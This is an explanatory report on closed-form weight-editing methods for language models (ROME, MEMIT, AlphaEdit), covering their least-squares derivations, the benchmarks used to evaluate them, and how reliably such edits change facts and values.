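# How reliably closed-form weight edits can change a language model's facts, values and behaviour

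## What a closed-form weight edit is and how it is tested

A closed-form weight edit is a way of changing a language model after its training has ended. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Training sets these numbers through many small corrections. A closed-form edit changes only one or a few of the matrices and calculates their new values directly from a formula, the solution to a least-squares problem. Researchers developed the technique to correct single facts, such as an outdated name for a country's head of government. The best-known methods are ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Some researchers now apply the same mathematics to a model's refusals or its moral judgments, which is much harder.

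The standard example is the Eiffel Tower. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed one matrix in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, so that the model would place the tower in Rome. They then tried prompts very different from the sentence used to make the edit. The edited model responded to a prompt about getting from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower with a train journey to Rome of nearly six hours. When the prompt was about what stands across from the tower, it gave the Vatican and added that the Colosseum was a few blocks away. A model that had only memorised a new sentence would not be expected to respond this way, and the researchers treat the difference as one between knowing a fact and saying it.

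### The matrix that the edit changes

A model like GPT-J cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer two modules read a token's vector and add something to it. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Because the modules only ever add, the vector is a running total, and researchers call it the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $l$ of GPT-J does this to a token's vector $h$:

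$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}, \qquad m^{l} = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\,h^{l-1}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward block. The block's first matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, expands the vector, typically to four times its length. A simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ then shrinks or zeroes many of the entries, and the second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, returns the vector to its original length. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

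Closed-form edits change $W_{\text{out}}$ because of an idea from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In that paper, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each feed-forward block works like a memory. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a typical model's weights. In this account, each row of a block's first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text. Each key has a matching value in the second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, and the block adds that value to its output in proportion to how strongly the key responds.

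To test this, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. Some patterns were shallow, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics, such as television shows. The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word of its key's strongest fragment at most about 3.5% of the time, which is low but thousands of times better than chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of these memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's combined prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. The experiment therefore supports the view that these blocks act as memories, but it doesn't suggest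 that any one fact is stored in a single memory.

Meng and colleagues, who designed ROME, drew the same conclusion. They still described a memory, but treated the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$ as one linear associative memory instead of dividing it into cells. Engineers have used that term since the 1970s for a matrix $W$ that returns a stored vector $v$ when multiplied by a vector $k$, so that $Wk \approx v$. The editing literature still uses "key" for the entire vector that enters the matrix and "value" for the entire vector that leaves it. The key-value reading remains an interpretation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still introduces it as one way to interpret the block.

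Facts are represented as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The key stands for the subject, and the value carries what the model has stored about it. Editing a triple takes three steps. First, the editor runs the model on several short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", takes the vector entering $W_{\text{out}}$ at the last token of the name in each text, and averages these vectors into one key. Second, the editor searches, by repeated small adjustments, for a target value that would make the model answer "Rome" if the block returned it. Third, the editor uses the formula to calculate the change to $W_{\text{out}}$ that maps this key to this value while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. Only the third step is closed-form, since the search for the target value is ordinary numerical optimisation, though it does not change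 the weights. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the whole procedure took about two seconds on one graphics card.

### From one fact to thousands

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the ROME paper, Meng, Bau and colleagues credit the rule behind the last step to a 2020 project by David Bau and others, which used it to rewrite image-generating networks. ROME (2022) brought the rule to language models, editing one fact at a time.

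Later in 2022, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT solves for many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. When they used it to put 10,000 false facts into GPT-J at once, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of cases. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the figure was 50.2%, about what chance would give with two options.

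*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) dealt with long series of edits by restricting each change to key directions that a large sample of existing knowledge hardly uses. After 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3, an eight-billion-weight model from Meta, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the same preference test, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME.

The comparison mixes two different settings. Batch editing computes all the edits at once, while sequential editing applies each edit to a model that already carries the earlier ones and any damage they did. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) adds a third setting, a sequence of batches, which is probably closest to how people would maintain a real system. Many published scores come from neither batch nor sequential editing. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues,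 2023) points out that the default procedure was to make one edit, test the model and undo the edit before making the next, so a score of 99% obtained this way describes many models with one edit each.

Fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval are older alternatives to closed-form editing. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but by further training on examples. Prompting and retrieval leave the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the model's input. Retrieval first looks the fact up in an external store.

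### Four measures

Four measures dominate the literature. For the Eiffel Tower edit, typical test prompts look like this:

| Measure | Test prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of … | Rome |
| Generality | To visit the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to … | Rome |
| Locality | The Louvre Museum is located in the city of … | Paris |
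| Portability | Where can I eat lunch near the Eiffel Tower? | Somewhere in Rome |

Success rate is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt that defined the edit. Papers also call it efficacy or, confusingly, reliability. Generality is the share of rewordings of that prompt to which the edited model gives the new answer. Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated prompts to which it gives the same answer as before the edit.

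Portability was the last of these measures to be introduced. Yao and colleagues added it because existing tests reworded the prompts so little. In their example, an edit changes where the computer scientist Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The test question is which city he lived in as a student, and the answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. They also tested whether an edit still works when the prompt uses another name for the subject, and whether it works in reverse, from the object back to the subject. The distinction between portability and generality is loose, since booking a flight to Rome already takes a small inference from the tower being there.

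### CounterFact and ZsRE

Most of the numbers in this field come from two collections of test prompts. One is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME. Each of its 21,919 records asks for an edit that inserts a false fact. An unedited model rates the false answer as unlikely, so an edit cannot succeed by slightly strengthening an answer the model already half predicted. One record moves Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings of the prompt (such as "Gazi University is headquartered in"), ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, and some openings for longer text. The neighbourhood prompts test for spillover, which should show up in them first because their keys lie close to the edited one.

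ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older set of question-and-answer pairs whose edits insert true facts. In one sample record, the question is what year the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service. The rewording is a clumsy paraphrase of that question, and the locality question is about an unrelated event, the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. Meng and colleagues themselves considered this a poor way to detect damage, since an edit is far more likely to affect related subjects than a random one.

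Scoring matters as much as the prompts. On CounterFact, an edit usually counts as a success if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara", even if it would have written something else. The neighbourhood test is similarly lenient, because the model passes as long as the edit has not made it rate that one new answer as more likely. On ZsRE, locality figures from different papers may not be comparable. For MEMIT on GPT-J, Yao and colleagues report 99.6% after single edits, and Meng and colleagues report 26.6% after 10,000. The first figure measures agreement with the model's own earlier answers. The second measures accuracy on the questions, and unedited GPT-J scored only 27.0%, so it does not show a collapse in locality.

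In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch. They put 2,000 ZsRE locality questions to an unedited Llama 3, and its answers agreed with the dataset's on only about a third of them. The usual token-by-token score was 40.6% on the questions where model and dataset agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so it barely depends on whether the model has the knowledge that the edit is supposed to preserve. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which needs no reference answer and matches the definition of locality.

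Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which can inflate success rates. While scoring a several-token answer, they feed the model the correct earlier tokens, so one wrong token doesn't affect the rest. In ordinary use, the model has only its own earlier tokens to build on. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with letting the model write freely. Every method scored lower when the model wrote freely, and the weaker methods dropped the most. Recent work has started to account for this. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports locality under both procedures and adds five general benchmarks, including Winogrande, which tests commonsense reasoning about what a pronoun refers to.

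### What "reliable" has to mean

Because an edit can have a high success rate despite all of this, this report uses "reliable" more broadly than most of the papers do. An edit is reliable if the change appears everywhere it should and nowhere else, if it lasts, and if the model keeps its general ability. Success rate, generality and portability indicate whether the change appears where it should, and locality indicates whether it appears elsewhere. Mazzia and colleagues describe a way to check whether edits last, which is to retest every earlier edit after the whole sequence has been made. General ability needs separate benchmarks, because enough edits can destroy a model's command of language.

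For a fact, this standard is demanding but clear. The subject has a name that appears in most prompts where the fact matters, and that name supplies the key. But the edit depends heavily on the name. Jacques Thibodeau's *But is it really in Rome* (2022) repeated the Eiffel Tower edit and found that prompts that did not name the tower produced the same sort of text as before, such as text about the Colosseum. The edited model placed the tower in Rome for some prompts and still in Paris for others.

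A value or a disposition has no such name. Situations that call for honesty, for example, share no subject token, and no single word, like "Rome", has to appear in a correct response. It is also unclear which prompts should count as unrelated, since a model edited to be more honest should presumably still write fiction and play poker. What papers measure as portability is a desirable extra for a fact but nearly the whole purpose of a value, which has to work in situations nobody listed beforehand. The tolerance for error is also smaller. A corrected fact that survives 95% of rewordings is useful, but if a refusal survives only 95%, people can look for the rewordings that get past it.

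Nobody designed the original methods to change values or behaviour. Meng and colleagues state that MEMIT covers only one-directional triples, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. They also exclude procedural knowledge, among much else. In 2023, Yao and colleagues listed personality, opinions and beliefs as possible targets but called them relatively unexplored. Thibodeau hoped that some descendant of ROME might one day redirect a model's goals, but found editing techniques "much too finicky" for that. One of his small experiments suggests why, even though it involved cheese, a much easier concept to define than honesty. He changed a model's association between cheese and what it is made from. The French word "fromage" kept the old association, though it names the same concept, while cheddar, feta and gouda, which he had not edited, sometimes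 picked up the new one.

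## Deriving the update from a least-squares problem

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit start from the same problem: change a matrix so that it returns a new value for one key and nearly the old values for all the others. If keys never overlapped, this would be easy. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, begin with that case. Suppose the keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ have length one and are all perpendicular to one another, and let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be their values. Then the matrix

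$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

stores every pair without error. The product $k_i^\top k_j$ is zero for two different keys and one for a key with itself, so $Wk_j = v_j$. Adding $v k^\top$ to the matrix stores a further pair, and the old values stay exactly as they were, provided the new key is perpendicular to all the old ones. Keys with $N$ entries leave room for at most $N$ such pairs.

Language models are far from this case. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, and the model produces a new key for every token it reads. These keys overlap, so a change made for one also affects others. An editing method therefore needs to measure this damage and minimise it. Closed-form methods use squared distance as the measure, mainly because they can then find the minimum by solving linear equations.

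### Exact insertion: ROME

Write $W$ for the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, $k$ for the subject's key and $v_*$ for the target value. The residual $r = v_* - Wk$ is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix returns now. The unknown is the change $\Delta W$. For exact insertion, the edited matrix must satisfy $(W + \Delta W)k = v_*$, which is the same as

$$\Delta W\,k = r.$$

Infinitely many matrices do this. In GPT-2 XL, each row of $\Delta W$ has 6,400 entries and only one equation to satisfy. To choose among the candidates, the editor runs the model on a sample of ordinary text (Wikipedia, in ROME's case), records the keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ that enter the matrix, and works out how far a given $\Delta W$ would move their values on average:

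$$D(\Delta W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\Delta W\,k_i\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top\right), \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i k_i^\top.$$

We call $D$ the disturbance. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $C$ is the key covariance. Its diagonal shows how strongly the text uses each entry of the key, and its off-diagonal entries show which key entries tend to be active together. The calculation uses the sample only through $C$, so the editor can compute $C$ once and then discard the text.

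The task is now to minimise $D$ subject to $\Delta W k = r$. The standard tool is a Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with one multiplier for each entry of the output. With the multipliers collected in a vector $\Lambda$, it reads

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top\right) - \Lambda^\top(\Delta W\,k - r).$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $\Delta W$ is zero, which gives $\Delta W\,C = \Lambda k^\top$. Multiplying on the right by the inverse of $C$ gives $\Delta W = \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$, since $C$ is symmetric. Only $\Lambda$ is still unknown, and the constraint determines it: $\Lambda\,(k^\top C^{-1}k) = r$. The bracket is a single number, so one can divide by it. The result is ROME's update:

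$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

A column vector times a row vector gives a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. It helps to give that row a name. Let $a = C^{-1}k\,/\,(k^\top C^{-1}k)$ be the input direction of the edit, so that $\Delta W = r a^\top$. For any key $q$ whatsoever, the edited matrix then returns

$$(W + \Delta W)\,q = Wq + (a^\top q)\,r.$$

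The number $a^\top q$ is the share of the intended change that reaches $q$, and it equals one for the edited key. At the level of this matrix, locality means that $a^\top q$ stays close to zero for all other keys. Unintended changes lie along the same vector $r$ as the intended one, so an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome adds some positive or negative multiple of $r$ to the value for the Louvre.

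Meng and colleagues derive the formula from a stronger assumption, that training has left $W$ as the best least-squares fit to some set of stored pairs. They then look for the best fit to those pairs and the new one together. The assumption is doubtful, since training minimises errors in predicting the next token, not in reproducing vectors. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, derive the same update without it, by requiring only that the new outputs stay close to the old ones, whatever those were.

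The closed form depends on the edited step being linear. In the image generators that Bau and colleagues edited, the layer applied nonlinear operations after the matrix, so no formula gave the exact answer. They kept the direction $C^{-1}k$ and searched numerically for the best $\Lambda$. In a language model, the output of $W_{\text{out}}$ goes straight into the residual stream, so the formula is exact for this one step.

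### Why the inverse of C appears

Changing the weights along a direction used heavily in the text disturbs many sampled values at once. Multiplying the key by $C^{-1}$ shrinks its components along such directions and enlarges its components along rarely used ones.

A change of coordinates gives the same result. We replace every key $k$ by $\tilde k = C^{-1/2}k$, which rescales the key space so that the sampled keys have the same mean square in every direction. In these coordinates, the disturbance is the sum of the squared entries of the transformed update matrix, and the smallest matrix that sends $\tilde k$ to $r$ is $r\tilde k^\top/\|\tilde k\|^2$. Converting back to the original coordinates adds a second factor of $C^{-1/2}$, and the two factors multiply to give $C^{-1}$.

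$C$ has an inverse only if the sampled keys point in enough different directions. For GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues note, the sample must contain at least 6,400 linearly independent keys, and in practice editors collect far more. The condition has an awkward side, however. If the sampled keys span the whole space, the new key is a weighted sum of them, and no matrix can change the value of the sum while leaving the value of every part alone. An exact edit must then disturb something. Putting ROME's update back into $D$ shows how much:

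$$D_{\min} = \frac{\|r\|^2}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The denominator is large when the key points in directions that are rare in the sample, so unusual keys are cheap to edit.

### An example in two dimensions

Take keys with only two entries, and suppose the sample consists of the keys $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With so few keys it is simpler to let $C$ be the sum of the products $k_i k_i^\top$ instead of their average, which gives

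$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging would halve $C$ but leave ROME's update unchanged, because $C^{-1}$ appears in both the update's numerator and its denominator. The sample uses the first axis four times as much as the second. The new key, $k = (1,1)$, lies between the two axes.

ROME's formula gives $C^{-1}k = (0.25,\,1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 1.25$, so the input direction is $a = (0.2,\,0.8)$. The value for the new key moves by $(0.2 + 0.8)\,r = r$, which is the full change wanted. The value for $(2,0)$ moves by $0.4\,r$ and the value for $(0,1)$ by $0.8\,r$. In units of $\|r\|^2$, the disturbance is $0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80$, which equals the predicted minimum of $1/1.25$.

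An editor who ignored $C$ would make the change along the key itself, with $a = (0.5,\,0.5)$. This also inserts the new value exactly, but the two old values move by $r$ and $0.5\,r$, a disturbance of $1.25$. Using $C$ reduces the disturbance by about a third, but the value for $(0,1)$ moves further under ROME than it would if the editor ignored $C$. This happens because the formula minimises the total disturbance, which shifts the change towards directions in which the sampled keys have smaller components.

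That can weaken the edit when a user rewords the prompt. Suppose a question about the same subject produces the key $(1,\,0.8)$ instead of $(1,1)$. ROME's edit then delivers $84\%$ of the change, compared with $90\%$ for the version without $C$. If the rewording instead produces $(0.8,\,1)$, ROME delivers $96\%$. Using the inverse of $C$ makes the edit less sensitive to changes in the key along common directions and more sensitive to changes along rare ones.

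Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 200 samples from a benchmark of edits that change several facts about one subject. They compared the keys from plain statements, such as those used for editing, with the keys from questions and instructions. The keys were very similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.92, but the edit's contribution to the value differed between the prompt forms by about 26.1 units. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced this difference to 17.4. The researchers also estimated how much random noise could be added to the target value before the model stopped giving the new answer reliably. When several facts about one subject had to share a single target value, the limit was 23.3, so a deviation of 26.1 was enough to break the edit.

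For isolated edits, however, the tolerance was 92.9, so the same deviation would have done little harm. The "trap" is mainly a problem for subjects with several edited facts. Liu and colleagues go further and call $C$ redundant, because keys for different subjects are nearly perpendicular anyway (one pair had a cosine similarity of 0.04). That evidence covers subject names, but the sample behind $C$ contains ordinary text, and the edit should also preserve the values for all the other tokens in it.

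### Many facts at once: MEMIT

Exact insertion extends to a batch. Put the $u$ new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their residuals as the columns of $R$. The constraint becomes $\Delta W K = R$, and the same Lagrangian argument gives

$$\Delta W = R\,(K^\top C^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C^{-1}.$$

Gupta and colleagues derived this batch version of ROME and named it EMMET. The matrix $K^\top C^{-1}K$ has one row and one column for each edit and contains the overlaps between the new keys. Its inverse corrects each edit for interference from the others.

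The inverse doesn't exist if two of the new keys coincide, as they can when a batch contains two facts about the same subject. A single key would then need two different values, which no matrix can provide. If two keys are merely close, the inverse exists but magnifies small rounding errors. Gupta and colleagues found the inversion unstable in practice and added 0.1 to each of the matrix's diagonal entries. This stabilises the calculation but makes the insertion slightly inexact.

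MEMIT gives up exactness from the start. It treats an error on a new fact and a disturbance of an old value as two costs and minimises their weighted sum:

$$\|\Delta W K - R\|^2 + \lambda\,\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top\right).$$

No constraint remains, so it is enough to set the derivative to zero: $(\Delta W K - R)K^\top + \lambda\,\Delta W C = 0$. Collecting the terms in $\Delta W$ gives $\Delta W(KK^\top + \lambda C) = RK^\top$, and hence

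$$\Delta W = RK^\top\,(KK^\top + \lambda C)^{-1}.$$

Here $KK^\top$ plays the same role for the new keys as $\lambda C$ does for the old ones. Two edits with the same key no longer make the update impossible to compute. When $\lambda$ is small, the edited matrix maps the shared key to roughly the average of the two target values, so the edit may fail for both facts.

The weight $\lambda$ can be read as the number of keys the layer stored in training. To derive MEMIT, Meng and colleagues wanted the sum of $kk^\top$ over all these keys, which nobody can observe. They assumed that the keys resemble a random sample of the layer's inputs, so the sum is the average $C$ multiplied by the number of stored keys. Since that number is unknown, they tune $\lambda$ instead. A typical value is 15,000, which in effect counts each new fact as one key against 15,000 old ones.

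For a single edit the formula simplifies to

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{\lambda + k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

This is ROME's update with $\lambda$ added to the denominator. MEMIT's update has the same direction but a different length, and it produces the fraction $s/(\lambda + s)$ of the wanted change, where $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$. In the two-dimensional example, with $\lambda = 1$, the input direction is $(0.11,\,0.44)$ and the fraction is $1.25/2.25$, or about $56\%$. The disturbance depends on the square of this fraction, so it falls faster than the edit does, from $0.80$ to $0.25$.

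A $\lambda$ of 15,000 is much larger than 1, but $s$ is also much larger in a real model. The average of $k^\top C^{-1}k$ over the sample always equals the number of entries in a key, which is 14,336 for Llama 3. With $\lambda$ at 15,000, a key with that average value of $s$ would receive $14{,}336/29{,}336$ of the change, or about $49\%$. A key in rarer directions would receive more. MEMIT also applies the formula to a series of layers in turn, so later layers can add some of the change that earlier ones did not deliver. After editing each layer, it measures what is still missing and assigns the next layer an equal share of the remainder.

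This spreading is separate from the least-squares formula, and Gupta and colleagues tested the formula without it by changing only one layer. They edited 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time. ROME and MEMIT had the same overall score on GPT-J, 92.3, which is a mean of success rate, generality and locality. The methods differed slightly on Llama 2, a seven-billion-weight model. Generality was 96.7% for ROME and 91.7% for MEMIT, while locality was 80.8% for ROME and 82.8% for MEMIT. The formulas predict this kind of difference, since MEMIT's shorter push in the same direction should carry over less to rewordings and also affect other facts less. For large batches, a single layer was often not enough. MEMIT could handle 4,096 edits in one layer of GPT-J, but only 1,024 in GPT-2 XL and 256 in Llama 2.

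### Forbidding some directions: AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's penalty on weight changes in frequently used key directions with a hard constraint. If $K_0$ is the matrix of preserved keys, Fang and colleagues require the weight change to satisfy $\Delta W K_0 = 0$ exactly, so that every preserved value stays the same.

To find the permitted directions, they break $K_0K_0^\top$ into its eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions in key space, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how much the preserved keys use it. A direction with eigenvalue zero is one that no preserved key touches. Such directions form the null space. With the corresponding eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, the projection

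$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top$$

removes everything from a key except its component in the null space. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the preserved keys alone, because $PK_0 = 0$. Working with $K_0K_0^\top$ instead of $K_0$ loses nothing, since the two have the same null space, and it saves a great deal of memory. $K_0$ has 100,000 columns, one for each sampled fact from Wikipedia. $P$ does not depend on the edits, so one calculation serves for all of them.

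The projection already takes care of the old values, so Fang and colleagues drop the preservation term from the objective. They add a penalty on the size of the change to keep the calculation stable:

$$\|\Delta P K - R\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once ($P^2 = P$), gives $\Delta P\,(KK^\top P + I) = RK^\top P$. The change that AlphaEdit adds to the weights is therefore

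$$\Delta W = \Delta P = RK^\top P\,(KK^\top P + I)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In a long series of edits, a further term in the bracket protects the facts edited earlier.

In practice the eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero. Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue below $10^{-2}$ as zero, so the preserved values can still move slightly. This cut-off is an absolute number, unlike anything in ROME's formula. Whether a direction's eigenvalue falls below it therefore depends on how large the keys are and on whether one sums or averages over the sample.

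The two-dimensional example has no null space either, as its eigenvalues are 4 and 1. Suppose the cut-off lies between them, so that the second axis counts as unused. Projecting $k = (1,1)$ onto that axis leaves $(0,1)$, and the exact edit in this direction has $a = (0,1)$. This edit leaves the value for $(2,0)$ unchanged but moves the value for $(0,1)$ by the whole of $r$, as far as it moves the value for $k$. AlphaEdit's penalty on size then shrinks the edit, much as $\lambda$ does in MEMIT. With keys this small, the penalty halves $a$ to $(0,\,0.5)$.

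| Update | Input direction | Share of the change delivered | Disturbance at (2,0) | Disturbance at (0,1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, ignoring $C$ | (0.50, 0.50) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| ROME | (0.20, 0.80) | 100% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| MEMIT, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.11, 0.44) | 56% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Projection only | (0, 1) | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AlphaEdit, with its size penalty | (0, 0.50) | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

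The pure projection causes more total disturbance than ROME's update, because ROME's update minimises total disturbance over all exact edits. The case for projecting depends on the keys in a real model having almost no component along the second axis. If that axis had an eigenvalue of $0.01$ instead of 1, the projected edit would cause a total disturbance of only $0.01$, and ROME's update would be almost identical to it.

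### Two limits of one objective

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, fit all of these updates into one objective with two weights:

$$\lambda_1\,\|\Delta W K - R\|^2 + \lambda_2\,\|\Delta W K_0\|^2.$$

The first weight is the price of missing a new value and the second the price of moving an old one. The minimum is

$$\Delta W = \lambda_1 RK^\top\left(\lambda_1 KK^\top + \lambda_2 K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1},$$

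which is MEMIT's update in slightly different notation. Only the ratio of the weights matters. Writing $C_0$ for $K_0K_0^\top$, and assuming that it has an inverse, one can rearrange the solution with a standard matrix identity:

$$\Delta W = R\left(K^\top C_0^{-1}K + \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}I\right)^{-1}K^\top C_0^{-1}.$$

As $\lambda_1$, the weight on matching the new values, grows without limit, the term with the ratio vanishes and the update becomes the exact batch formula. With only one edit, this formula is ROME's update, so ROME is equivalent to MEMIT with an infinite weight on the new fact.

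At the other extreme, $\lambda_2$ grows without limit and any movement of an old value becomes intolerable. The solution then tends to

$$\Delta W = RK^\top P\,(PKK^\top P)^{\dagger},$$

where $P$ again projects onto the null space of the preserved keys. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it is not zero. Adding a small multiple of the identity, so that an ordinary inverse exists, gives an update of AlphaEdit's form.

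This second limit needs a true null space. Liu and colleagues prove it for linearly independent preserved keys, and a set of such keys cannot have more members than a key has entries. For Llama 3 the maximum is 14,336 keys, far fewer than the 100,000 facts that AlphaEdit samples. If the preserved keys span the whole space, $P$ is zero and the edit shrinks to zero in the limit. This happens in the two-dimensional example. As $\lambda$ rises from 1 to 10 to 100, the share of the change that MEMIT delivers falls from $56\%$ to $11\%$ to about $1\%$, and the edit's direction never turns towards $(0,1)$.

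Getting the projected edit requires changing $C$ itself by replacing the eigenvalue 1 with 0. MEMIT's formula then gives $(0,1)$ for every positive $\lambda$, because an exact edit along the second axis now adds no penalty. AlphaEdit is the limit of the weighted objective only after this rounding. In a real model, AlphaEdit therefore differs from MEMIT less in how heavily it weights old knowledge than in treating faintly used directions as unused.

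### What the formula guarantees

Given $W$, $k$, $r$ and an invertible $C$, ROME's update produces the unique matrix that, among all those returning the new value for $k$, disturbs the sampled keys least on average. MEMIT's update is the unique best compromise for its $\lambda$. AlphaEdit leaves a key's value exactly unchanged if the key lies entirely in the directions above the cut-off. Fine-tuning has no comparable guarantee, because its result depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. The guarantees for the other three methods cover only one linear map and the keys in one sample.

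Even "exact" insertion is exact only for the key used in the formula. In ROME, that key is an average over 50 short texts, so a real prompt produces a slightly different key, $k + \delta$, and receives $1 + a^\top\delta$ times the intended change. The derivation does not guarantee that $a^\top\delta$ is small.

The formula does not directly protect inputs outside the sample. In the example, a key of $(0,3)$ would receive $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ times the intended change under ROME, more than the edited key receives. This does little harm if the sample contained few such keys because they are rare everywhere. But if the sample contained few because someone chose the wrong text, the formula makes larger changes to inputs that matter, and $D$ does not reveal this.

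The calculation also leaves out the later layers. The output of $W_{\text{out}}$ passes through many more attention modules and feed-forward blocks, which may amplify one small disturbance and absorb another of the same size. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Moir* that, for exact insertion, giving more weight to disturbances in the output directions that later layers are sensitive to would not change the update. Let $G$ be an invertible matrix of such weights, so that the quantity to minimise is $\operatorname{tr}(G\,\Delta W\,C\,\Delta W^\top)$. The Lagrangian condition becomes $G\,\Delta W\,C = \Lambda k^\top$, so $\Delta W = (G^{-1}\Lambda)(C^{-1}k)^\top$. The constraint $\Delta W k = r$ determines the whole vector $G^{-1}\Lambda$, so $G$ drops out of the solution. Once the editor has specified the new value in full, the only remaining choice is which inputs trigger the change.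 Output weights could in principle affect the update under MEMIT's softer objective, but that objective currently contains none.

In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) define damage as an increase in the model's loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises, on a set of reference texts. An edit that leaves a layer's outputs on those texts unchanged also leaves the loss unchanged, but the loss can stay the same even when the outputs change, because many such changes don't affect the final prediction. They prove that, for a given layer, every direction AlphaEdit permits belongs to a larger set of directions that leave the loss unchanged to second order. Null-space editing is therefore stricter than necessary on the reference texts, though it guarantees nothing about other texts. Using the larger set requires giving up the one-step formula, so CrispEdit trains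 the weights by gradient descent and projects each step onto that set.

The derivation also does not depend on what the edit means. As Bau and colleagues point out, the direction $C^{-1}k$ depends only on the key and the key statistics. The target value enters only through $r$, so replacing $r$ with any other vector of the same length leaves the input direction, the leakage and the minimum disturbance unchanged. A residual that makes the model refuse a dangerous request can therefore cause the same disturbance as one that makes it produce gibberish, and the formula minimises that disturbance in both cases.

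## Choosing the layer and the target value

Only the last step of an edit, the least-squares solution, is closed-form. Researchers choose the layer by experiment and find the target value by gradient descent through the rest of the network. The formula installs whatever value it is given, so solving it exactly does not correct a badly chosen layer or target. Some of the worst failures of ROME and MEMIT came from these inputs.

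### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues devised a procedure called causal tracing to choose ROME's layer. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record the vector at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
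3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

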